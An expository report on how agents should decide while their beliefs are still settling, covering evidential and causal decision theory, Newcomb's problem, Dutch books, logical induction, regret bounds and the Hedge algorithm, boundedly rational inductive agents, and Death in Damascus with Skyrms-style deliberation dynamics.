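# Decision-making by agents that must act before their beliefs have settled

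## What does it mean to act before beliefs have settled?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is uncertain what its actions will lead to. The agent has a set of actions to choose from, probabilities that express how strongly it believes different things about the world, and utilities, which are numbers that express how much it prefers one outcome to another. Philosophers mostly judge a decision theory by what it recommends to an agent whose beliefs are already in order. Learning theorists more often ask what an agent does in the limit, as its experience grows without bound. But agents also have to act long before they reach that limit. For example, a doctor may have to pick a treatment after only the first dozen patients of a trial, and a chess program may run out of time before it finishes its search.

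### A sequence of decisions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a simple model of the situation. In each round, the agent faces a decision problem, which is a finite set of options. It picks one option, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and learns what it can from that reward before the next round. The problems may differ from round to round, and the agent's earlier choices may affect which problem comes next. With each choice, the agent can also state the reward it expects.

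The model does not define what the agent would have received from the options it did not choose. An agent that avoids an option therefore gets no direct evidence about it, which is enough to let a mistaken low estimate persist. The model also deliberately simplifies the problem by having the agent try to learn which option yields the most in the present round, regardless of how that choice affects later rounds. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, drop this simplification and let the agent care about the sum of its utilities over a fixed lifetime. Such an agent has to choose a policy, which is a rule specifying the action to take for each thing it might observe or compute.

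The learning period is the set of rounds before an agent's estimates come within a stated error of their long-run values. Suppose a slot machine pays $1 on 70% of pulls, and the agent estimates the payout by averaging the results it has seen. If two of the first five pulls win, the estimate is 0.40. After five hundred pulls it might be 0.68 and stay close to that. With a stated error of 0.05, the fifth pull falls inside the learning period and the five-hundredth falls outside it. The length of the period depends on the chosen error, and the agent generally cannot tell when the period has ended, because it would need to know the long-run value.

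### Evidence, computation and one's own choice

A belief can be unsettled because evidence is still arriving. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer whose program we know but whose input depends on a coin toss we did not see. However long we think, we can learn how the coin landed only by looking. We then update our beliefs using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of new observations.

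Beliefs may also be unsettled because a computation is unfinished. In the same example, the program might instead report whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd. The definition of π already fixes the answer, so a person who does not know it can find out by calculating, without any more information about the world. This kind of uncertainty, about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet computed, is called logical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, defines it as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs.

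Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about the result of an unfinished calculation. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, as it implies every mathematical truth. The probability axioms require that whenever A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. So, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. The axioms in effect describe a logically omniscient agent, one that has already finished every calculation.

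Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a choice between a sure 0.6 and an option that pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, either 0 or 1. The textbook advice is to compute the digit and choose accordingly, which no realistic agent can do. If the agent can predict remote digits no better than chance, it should take the sure 0.6, because the gamble is worth about 0.5. Under their theory, an agent that faces many such choices must come to treat the digits as even bets, but only in the limit. It can bet poorly on π early on and still meet the theory's requirements.

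The remaining source of unsettled belief is the agent's forecast of its own choice. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an example with three boxes, of which the agent may take one. A transparent box holds £100. A very good predictor has filled the other two according to what it expected the agent to do:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
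| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

Suppose the agent starts by treating the three predictions as equally likely. The red box is then worth about £103 on average and the other two boxes £100 each, so the agent leans towards red. This leaning is evidence about what the predictor foresaw. Once the agent becomes confident that the predictor expected red, the green box looks better than the red one, at £130 against £120. If the agent now leans towards green, it should expect only £70 from that box, and the transparent box looks best.

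An agent can find out how a coin landed by looking at it, or work out an unknown digit of a number with enough computation. Observation and computation may both fail to settle what the agent itself will choose, because each new calculation can change that choice. Real agents usually face a mixture of these kinds of uncertainty, and a result about one does not necessarily apply to another.

### Expected utility and two ways to compute it

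The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where each weight is the probability that the act leads to that outcome. The weights must depend on the act. Suppose a student reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not bother. Her reasoning is mistaken because studying changes her chance of passing. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for this case. If she studies, she passes with probability 0.9 (utility 1) and fails with probability 0.1 (utility −8), for an expected utility of 0.1. If she does not, she passes with probability 0.2 (utility 5) and fails with probability 0.8 (utility −2), for an expected utility of −0.6, so she should study.

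"The probability of passing if she studies" can be read in two ways. On the evidential reading, it is the probability that the student passes, given the information that she studies. On the causal reading, it is the probability that she would pass if she were made to study. The two roughly agree in her case, but they can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, this is evidence that the next toss will land heads, although the first toss has no influence on the second.

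Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to take the action with the highest evidential expectation:

edt(a) = E(U | Act = a)

This is the expected utility given that the agent takes action a. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to take the action with the highest counterfactual expectation:

cdt(a) = E(U | do(Act = a))

This is the expected utility of bringing about action a by intervention. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To compute an expectation under do(Act = a), one deletes every arrow into the action, sets the action to a, and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged.

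Everitt and colleagues show how little separates the two formulas. Let s be a hidden state of the world that the action cannot affect, and let e be what the agent experiences after acting. Then

P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

with both sums running over all the hidden states. EDT weights each state by its probability given the action, and CDT weights it by its plain probability. Where the action carries no information about the hidden state, the two weights are equal and the theories agree. (The agent with the three boxes was calculating as CDT requires: it took the contents as given and revised its view of them only as its forecast of its own choice moved.) There are other formulations of CDT, some of which use the probability of statements such as "if I did a, then s would obtain" in place of interventions. They give the same recommendations in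 the standard cases.

Conditioning on an action creates a technical problem for learners. The probability of s given a is the probability of both divided by the probability of a, so it is undefined when the agent is certain that it will not take a. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a positive probability.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, divides the two theories most sharply. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and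 that utility equals dollars received.

For EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there:

edt(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

edt(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box. Under CDT, the agent's choice cannot affect what is already in the boxes. Let p be the probability that the million is in the box. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. CDT recommends taking both because that is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, even if the predictor is perfect.

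Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers nearly always leave richer. Their opponents reply that those people already had a full box in front of them when they chose. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both boxes, whatever she saw. Philosophers remain divided. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. They also describe a case where EDT tends to seem wrong. A parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill, so petting a kitten is evidence of infection but does not cause it. EDT implies that the agent should not pet the kitten, which looks like giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news.

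All of this assumes the agent knows that the predictor is 90% accurate. During its learning period the agent has to estimate the accuracy, and EDT's recommendation depends on that estimate. At 50% the prediction carries no information, and EDT, like CDT, favours taking two boxes by $1,000. An EDT agent that starts out thinking the predictor is guessing will therefore take both boxes, and will switch to one once its estimate rises above just 50.05%. CDT's ranking doesn't depend on any estimate here, but that is a peculiarity of Newcomb's problem. In the three-box problem, CDT's recommendation changed every time the agent's beliefs did.

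### Dutch books

A Dutch book can show that something is wrong with an agent's valuations. It is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together lose it money whatever happens. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and, never having compared the two beliefs, also 60% confident that it will not. It is willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells it both, the agent pays $1.20 and collects exactly $1, so it loses $0.20 whatever the weather, although each ticket looked fair by its own probabilities.

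Under the Dutch Book theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent whose prices violate the axioms of probability can be offered a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. Under a converse theorem, no such set exists if the prices obey the axioms, given suitable limits on which bets count. How much this proves is debatable. The agent loses nothing if it declines to bet, and a generous bookmaker could reverse the bets and give it a sure gain. The usual defence is that a Dutch book exposes a fault in the agent's valuations whether or not the agent ever loses money. The idea also extends beyond probabilities. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) constructs a Dutch book, spread over time, against causal decision theory (CDT).

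The test is too strict for an agent with unfinished computations. Suppose a remote binary digit of π is in fact a 1, and an agent that cannot compute it sells, for $0.50, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 1. Anyone who has calculated the digit can buy the ticket and be certain of a profit. Yet $0.50 is a reasonable price for someone who has not calculated it, and an agent that named an extreme price to avoid the loss would be claiming knowledge it lacked. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore set a weaker requirement for their logical inductors, which assign changing probabilities to logical sentences. A logical inductor must only prevent any efficient trader from making unlimited gains at bounded risk. The theory of logical induction calls such gains exploitation, so a finite loss does not count.

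### Standards and procedures

EDT and CDT, as defined above, are standards for judging which action is best by the agent's own probabilities and utilities. We can apply them after the fact, however the agent arrived at its choice. A procedure, by contrast, is a finite series of steps that a machine can run on the available information to return an action before the deadline. A driver who follows a habit may pick the route that maximises expected utility without calculating anything. But a program that tries to maximise expected utility directly may still be searching when it needs an answer, because many planning problems are too hard to solve exactly. Philosophers disagree about whether and how far such limits should shape theories of rationality (*Resource Bounded Agents*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

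More time does not always let an agent settle its beliefs. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that must choose between a sure payoff of 1/2 and an alternative that pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this same problem, chooses the sure 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent chooses deterministically and knows every logical fact, including what its program will do. If it knows that it will take the sure 1/2, the alternative is worth 1, so it should take the alternative. If it knows that it will take the alternative, the alternative is worth 0, so it should take the sure 1/2. No such agent can always choose as it should, so the standard for logically omniscient agents cannot be used as a design for a machine.

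The procedures theorists have built so far are modest by comparison. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is not a decision-making algorithm, that it uses its resources inefficiently, and that its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect. Oesterheld and colleagues rule out a general theory of how best to spend, say, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, and ask only that an agent learn to do well on problems it meets repeatedly. Two agents can both meet such a requirement and still behave quite differently for their first thousand rounds. When one of them makes a bad early choice, the choice alone does not reveal whether the fault lies with its decision theory or with the estimates it used. Learning theorists often measure the loss as regret, the difference between what the best fixed alternative in a given class would have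 earned and what the learner earned.

The first question about the learning period is what EDT and CDT recommend while the agent's estimates are still changing, including whether they disagree early on in cases where they later agree. The second is whether a bookmaker or an opponent can exploit any difference between early and long-run behaviour, and whether there is a limit to how much they can take. The third is how the agent should act in the meantime, since it cannot wait for its beliefs to settle.

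## How much may a rational learner lose early on?

A learner that starts out ignorant will make some bad choices, so any reasonable standard has to allow some losses. How large they may be depends on the theory. Logical induction allows any finite loss. Regret bounds, from the theory of online learning, limit the shortfall after a given number of rounds to a specific amount, but they require stronger assumptions. The theory of boundedly rational inductive agents doesn't need those assumptions, but it allows a total loss that grows forever, provided the average loss per round goes to zero.

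### Prices and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each sentence φ of a formal language has a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.75 on some day, anyone may buy or sell shares in φ at $0.75 that day. A separate program, the deductive process, publishes a growing list of theorems. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a common set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

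A trader is a program that places orders each day based on the prices so far, including that day's. It is efficient if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because otherwise some sentences would have no stable price. One example is the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." A trader should buy it at any price below 50 cents, since it is then true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, since it is then false. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling would profit at every price. A trader with a continuous strategy must neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the reasoner can set that price.

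Some shares never pay out, because neither the sentence nor its negation has a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least $10 even if neither is ever proved.

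A trader exploits a reasoner if the trader's net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits its prices. Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has put $5 at risk by then, and it gains a sure 50 cents on each later share. Its profit grows without limit, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor. If the reasoner instead raises the price to $1 on day 1,000, the trader's profit stops at about $500, which the criterion allows.

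### How large a finite loss can be

A reasoner that hasn't finished its computations cannot avoid every loss, but the logical induction criterion allows far more loss than is unavoidable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. For instance, if we set every price to zero on day 23, a trader could buy a million shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for nothing and make a million dollars. A larger order would have made more, so the criterion sets no maximum on early losses.

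The particular algorithm that they construct does better than this. It lists all the efficient traders and combines them into one large fund. The fund holds a copy of trader number k for each whole-dollar budget b, starting on day k, and scales that copy's trades down by a factor of 2^(k+b). On each day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the fund gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world, so the fund can never gain more than $1 in total. Because of the budgets, the other copies in the fund can lose at most $2 between them. The scaled-down gain of any one copy therefore stays below $3, and its full gain stays below

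3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

We calculated this cap from two inequalities in their proof. With a budget of $1, it is $6,144 for the tenth trader on the list and nearly $7 quadrillion for the fiftieth. So even where we can calculate the permitted loss, it depends mostly on how early the successful strategy appears in an arbitrary list.

### How soon the prices settle

A logical inductor's price for every sentence converges. Suppose the price of φ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy at each low and sell at each high, making at least 20 cents per swing without ever risking much. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so the swings must stop. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the same theory, gives the same theorem and a similar argument. The argument limits the number of swings but not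 the time between them.

Logical inductors can also learn to recognize theorems before the deductive process proves them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs, and no general proof of the pattern exists. For each input n, the statement that the output is 0, 1 or 2 is a theorem, because running the program would prove it. A logical inductor learns to price the nth statement near $1 by day n, however long the program would take to run. Garrabrant and colleagues call this learning in a timely manner. By their definition, for every error ε there is a day N after which the price of the nth statement on day n is within ε of the right value. N is the length of what this report calls the learning period. The definition puts no limit on N, so it could be a trillion days.

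They also prove that no general formula for the length can exist. Suppose a computable function f gave, for every provable sentence φ and every error ε, a deadline after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is provable by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and the other for an ε and a day after its deadline on which the price is 1 − ε or lower. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds. If it is not, another of their theorems shows that its price converges to something below $1, so the price misses the deadline for some small ε and the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability for a theory that can describe arbitrary computations, so f cannot exist.

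This result rules out a single computable deadline rule for all sentences, but rules could still exist for narrower classes, such as statements about one kind of program. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how much computing time an inductor uses each day and how quickly its prices settle, and they leave the size of that trade-off as an open problem.

### Regret against a list of experts

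Online learning theory does give deadlines. In each round, each of N experts recommends an action, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Regret here compares the learner with the best single expert. Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, is a well-known algorithm for keeping regret low. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the learner picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its advice. The learner then multiplies each expert's weight by e^(η·r), where r is what that expert's advice earned in the round and η is a learning rate that the designer sets.

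We can bound the regret by tracking the sum of the weights. The sum is at least as large as the best expert's weight, and it can only grow quickly if the learner itself is earning well. Comparing the two gives

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

after T rounds, where the expectation is over the learner's own random picks. The first term is the cost of not knowing at the start which expert is best, and a higher learning rate reduces it. The second term is the cost of reacting to luck, and a higher rate increases it. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives the Hedge bound:

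expected regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

With 16 experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is √(500 × 2.77), or about 37 units, so the learner expects to earn at most 37 units less than the best expert, or 0.037 per round. Over 100 rounds, with the learning rate reset to match, the bound is about 12 units, or 0.12 per round. Adding experts raises the bound slowly. With a million experts, it is 83 units for 1,000 rounds. The bound holds for every sequence of rewards, even one picked by an opponent who knows the whole algorithm, provided the opponent cannot foresee the learner's random picks.

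Total regret may still grow forever, since √T has no upper limit. Some growth is unavoidable, because even if the rewards are coin tosses, one of the 16 experts will get lucky, and its lead over the learner will grow roughly as √T. Regret bounds are thus looser than logical induction about the eventual total but much stricter about the first thousand rounds.

This strictness requires stronger assumptions about the actions the learner did not take. Hedge updates the weight of every expert in every round, so the learner has to see what each expert's advice would have earned. Someone who buys one share can check the prices of all the others the next day, but a doctor who gives a patient one drug doesn't see what another drug would have done. Theorists call the doctor's situation a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Algorithms for bandit problems, such as Exp4, estimate the missing rewards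 from the rounds in which the learner took each action. Their regret also grows only as √T, but with a larger multiplier that depends on the number of actions. Even a bandit problem assumes that each action not taken has a definite reward, though the learner never sees it.

### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

That last assumption causes trouble when the environment can predict the agent, as in the earlier choice between a sure 1/2 and an alternative that pays 1 only if the agent's program takes the sure 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues call this choice the Simplified Adversarial Offer, after the Adversarial Offer that Oesterheld and Conitzer used to argue against causal decision theory.

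Suppose a deterministic agent faces this offer 1,000 times and takes the sure 1/2 in k of the rounds. It earns k/2, because the alternative pays nothing whenever the agent takes it. An expert that always recommends the sure 1/2 earns 500. An expert that always recommends the alternative gets credit for 1 unit in each of the k rounds in which the agent did not take it, so it earns k. The agent's regret is therefore

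max(500, k) − k/2

This is at least 250, the value at k = 500. Over T rounds the minimum is T/4. Because this regret grows in proportion to T, no deterministic agent can match the sublinear regret that Hedge guarantees in its own setting.

An agent can avoid this if it can randomise in a way the environment cannot predict. Suppose it tosses a fair coin in each round, and the environment sets the alternative's payoff by running a copy of the program with a separate coin. The alternative then pays 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the agent's coin shows. Both options are worth 1/2 on average, and regret per round goes to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues grant that artificial agents can almost always randomise in this way, but they think a theory of rational choice should not depend on it, because we can imagine agents without independent randomness.

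They also object that minimising regret can mean earning less. In the example above, the deterministic agent with the lowest regret takes the sure 1/2 only 500 times and earns 250. An agent that takes it every time earns 500 but has a regret of 500. Their own example is a variant of Newcomb's problem with random choice. If the agent takes the first option with probability p, that option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second option always pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 3/4 per round and has a regret of 1/4 per round. One that always takes the second earns 1/4 per round and has no regret. A causal decision theorist could reply that, once the payoffs are in place, the second option never pays less than the first. The example won't persuade everyone, but it shows that the best fixed alternative can be a misleading benchmark when payoffs depend on how the agent chooses.

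### Promises, tests and coverage

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't refer to the rewards of actions the agent didn't take. The agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. Similarly, a hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The designer fixes a class of hypotheses, such as every program that runs within a certain time limit. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions.

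The first is *no overestimation*. For any positive ε, the agent's average estimate over the first T rounds minus its average reward over those rounds must be below ε for all large enough T.

The other condition is *coverage*. An agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises a higher reward than the agent's own estimate. A test set for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent chose what the hypothesis recommended, and the hypothesis's record is the total reward in those rounds minus the total it promised for them. An agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times, or if the record on some test set falls without limit as the rejections continue. An agent that keeps rejecting a hypothesis must therefore have followed its recommendations often enough to show that its promises are too high.

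Either condition is easy to meet without the other. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it chooses, and one that always estimates 1 covers every hypothesis, because no promise can exceed 1. The conditions constrain behaviour only in combination, as the Simplified Adversarial Offer shows. One hypothesis recommends the sure 1/2 and promises exactly 1/2. The reward always matches that promise, so the hypothesis's record is zero on every test set, and a BRIA may reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must also approach at least 1/2. The alternative yields no reward when taken, so the agent has to take the sure 1/2 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

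Theorem 3 of Oesterheld and colleagues generalises this argument. Suppose that in every round t the agent can efficiently compute a value L_t and efficiently identify an option guaranteed to yield at least L_t. Then in the limit, the average reward of a BRIA that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses is at least the average of the L_t. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection against schemes for extracting money, since an agent that could have guaranteed itself L_t in each round does at least as well on average in the limit.

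The protection applies to averages, so the total loss can still grow without limit, and in the Simplified Adversarial Offer it must. One hypothesis always recommends the alternative and promises 1. The agent never earns more than 1/2, so it would be overestimating if it matched that promise forever. It must therefore reject the hypothesis infinitely often, which requires testing it infinitely often. In each test, the agent loses half a unit compared with the sure option. If an opponent collected that half-unit each time, the opponent's gains would have no upper limit. A logical inductor must not lose money to any efficient trader in this way, but a BRIA that covers this hypothesis can't avoid it. However, the tests become so rare that the average loss per round from them goes to zero.

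### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by building one from an auction. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero. In each round, every hypothesis bids the lower of the reward it promises and its account balance. The highest bidder wins, the agent follows its recommendation, and the winning bid becomes the agent's estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance at the end of the round.

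For example, suppose three hypotheses promise 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 and hold 0.9, 0.3 and 2.0 in their accounts. They bid 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. The agent follows the hypothesis that bid 0.6. If the reward is 0.4, that hypothesis ends the round with 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.7, plus its allowance. A hypothesis that keeps promising too much drains its account and loses influence, but the allowance ensures that every hypothesis can eventually bid again.

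By Theorem 1, an auction of this kind produces a BRIA for any class of hypotheses that a program can list, provided each hypothesis runs within a common time limit. The agent needs only slightly more time, namely that limit multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Theorem 2 shows that some extra time is necessary, at least if the agent keeps facing real choices with estimates below 1. If the agent ran within the same limit, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. That hypothesis would outpromise the agent infinitely often, and the agent would never test it.

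The allowance determines how the agent behaves early on. Every hypothesis must receive an infinite amount over time, while the average amount paid out per round must go to zero. The example that Oesterheld and colleagues give is to pay the ith hypothesis 1/(n·i²) in round n. The proof of Theorem 1 shows that total overestimation can never exceed the total allowance paid so far. By round 1,000 this is

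(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/1,000) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...) ≈ 7.49 × 1.645 ≈ 12.3

The agent's estimates exceed its rewards by at most about 0.012 per round on average, but this bound does not measure how high the rewards are. An agent can have accurate estimates and still follow poor advice because a better hypothesis does not yet have enough wealth to bid.

The wait can be very long. If the ith hypothesis wins nothing in the meantime, it has (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n)/i² in its account after n rounds. The table shows how many rounds pass before it can bid 0.5. The second column uses the schedule above. The third uses a variant from the same proof, which pays the ith hypothesis only after round i so that a computer has to track only finitely many accounts. The last uses a schedule that pays more, 1/(√n·i²), and also meets the requirements.

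| Place in the list | 1/(n·i²) | 1/(n·i²), only after round i | 1/(√n·i²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | about 50 | about 316 | 9 |
| Fifth | about 150,000 | about 1.5 million | 49 |
| Tenth | about 3 × 10^21 | about 5 × 10^22 | about 660 |

These figures are calculated from the schedules and are not theorems about BRIAs. The criterion allows both shorter and longer waits. But the generous schedule raises the limit on total overestimation by round 1,000 from 12.3 to about 102. Any schedule involves this trade-off, because the designer must have handed out at least 50 units by the time 100 untried hypotheses each have enough to bid 0.5, and the limit on overestimation rises by the same amount.

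The waits also depend on richer hypotheses continuing to win. A hypothesis with very little money can win a round if the others have even less. It then pays its small bid, collects the full reward, and may be able to bid normally from then on.

To see how these rules work together, suppose there are only two hypotheses and the agent faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer 1,000 times. The first on the list recommends the alternative and promises 1, and the second recommends the sure 1/2 and promises 1/2. The allowance is 1/(n·i²), and the first hypothesis wins the opening tie at zero. It also wins rounds 2 and 3, earning nothing and losing its whole bid each time. In round 4 it can bid only 0.33, and the second hypothesis wins with a bid of 0.46. From round 5 the second hypothesis always bids 0.5 and breaks even whenever it wins. The first wins again only when its accumulated allowance exceeds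 0.5, which happens in rounds 5, 8, 13, 22, 36, 60, 99, 163, 269, 444 and 732. The agent therefore takes the alternative 14 times and earns 493 units, compared with the 500 it would have earned by always taking the sure option.

If we swap the two hypotheses and break the opening tie in favor of the sure one, the agent takes the alternative only three times and earns 498.5. Both versions meet the same criterion in the long run, and their early losses differ only because of the order of the list and the tie-break.

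### Do limit guarantees matter for actual decisions?

One objection to guarantees about the limit is that they don't constrain any decision an agent will actually face, since each happens in some finite round. The BRIA criterion is as permissive about early rounds as the logical induction criterion. We could replace a BRIA's first million choices and estimates with arbitrary ones, and it would still be a BRIA, provided the later problems and rewards stayed the same. The change adds a fixed amount to total overestimation, so its effect on the average per round goes to zero, and the test sets can leave out the first million rounds.

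Oesterheld and colleagues reply that we should not expect more, since no theory can give us, for example, the right odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The Simplified Adversarial Offer partly supports them. Its rules ensure that whichever option a deterministic program chooses in the first round, the other would have paid half a unit more, so no rule for first choices can be right on every problem.

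The reply works against someone who wants the correct first bet, but less well against someone who only asks for a bound on losses over the first thousand rounds, because Hedge provides one. Hedge can do so because it has a finite list of experts and sees what each would have earned. A BRIA may have to consider infinitely many hypotheses, and it learns only the reward of the option it took. A designer who shortens the list of hypotheses, or works in a setting where the rewards of untaken options are visible, can have a finite-time guarantee as well as a guarantee in the limit. Someone who wants to cover every efficient program has to accept that some good programs will come late in the list.

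Even a regret bound is of little use for judging a single choice. For one round and 16 experts, the Hedge bound is √(0.5 × 2.77), or about 1.18 units, which is more than the agent can lose in one round. The bound becomes informative only over a run of decisions. In the first few rounds, these learners' choices depend mainly on what their designers set beforehand, such as the experts' starting weights or the order of the hypotheses.

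## What if beliefs about one's own choice keep moving?

In the three-box problem, every change in the agent's forecast of its own choice changed which box looked best. Such a forecast may never settle, even within a single decision and without new observations.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the standard example in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen which city to look in, based on a highly reliable prediction of where the man will be. If the man is in that city tomorrow, he dies.

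Suppose survival is worth 1 to the man, death is worth 0, and the journey costs him 0.1. Let p be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. If he trusts the prediction completely, p is also his credence that Death will be in Aleppo, so

U(Aleppo) = 1 − p − 0.1

U(Damascus) = p

These are counterfactual expectations, since they hold Death's destination fixed. If the man is certain that he will flee, fleeing is worth −0.1 and staying is worth 1. If he is certain that he will stay, staying is worth 0 and fleeing is worth 0.9. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is certain of making it. Neither of his choices is ratifiable. The two are equally good only at p = 0.45, where each is worth 0.45. At this equilibrium, CDT gives him no reason to change his forecast.

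EDT has no such difficulty, at least in its simple form. Staying is worth 0 given that he stays, and fleeing is worth −0.1 given that he flees, whatever the value of p, so he should stay. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, draws the same contrast in a version where survival is worth 10, the journey subtracts 1 and the prediction is 99% reliable. Khan reports that a deliberating causal agent would flee with probability 0.474, although the payoffs in Khan's table make fleeing and staying equally good at about 0.449.

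### How the forecast moves

Suppose the man revises his forecast in steps, replacing p with

p + k(U(Aleppo) − U(Damascus))

where k measures how strongly he reacts to the difference. Each step multiplies his distance from 0.45 by 1 − 2k. If he starts out 90% confident that he will flee, his forecast moves as follows:

| Step | k = 0.25 | k = 0.75 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
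| 1 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.506 | 0.394 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.9 |

With k = 0.25 he approaches the equilibrium from above, and with k = 0.75 he overshoots it by less each time. With k = 1 he swings between 0.9 and 0 forever.

Skyrms developed this picture of deliberation in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). An undecided agent assigns a probability to each of its possible actions. The value of the status quo is the average of the actions' expected utilities, weighted by these probabilities. *Dynamic Deliberation* (Harper 1993) sets out Skyrms's two conditions on a rule for revising the probabilities. The rule may raise the probability of an action only if that action is better than the status quo, and it must raise the total probability of all such actions. Skyrms says that such a rule "seeks the good". If the agent's other beliefs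 respond continuously to the probabilities of its actions, every rule that seeks the good has the same equilibria.

The rules in the table's three columns all seek the good and share an equilibrium, but one never reaches it. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that in this problem an agent that adjusts continuously is sure to converge. An agent that moves in discrete steps may oscillate, but it can be made to converge if its reactions weaken over time.

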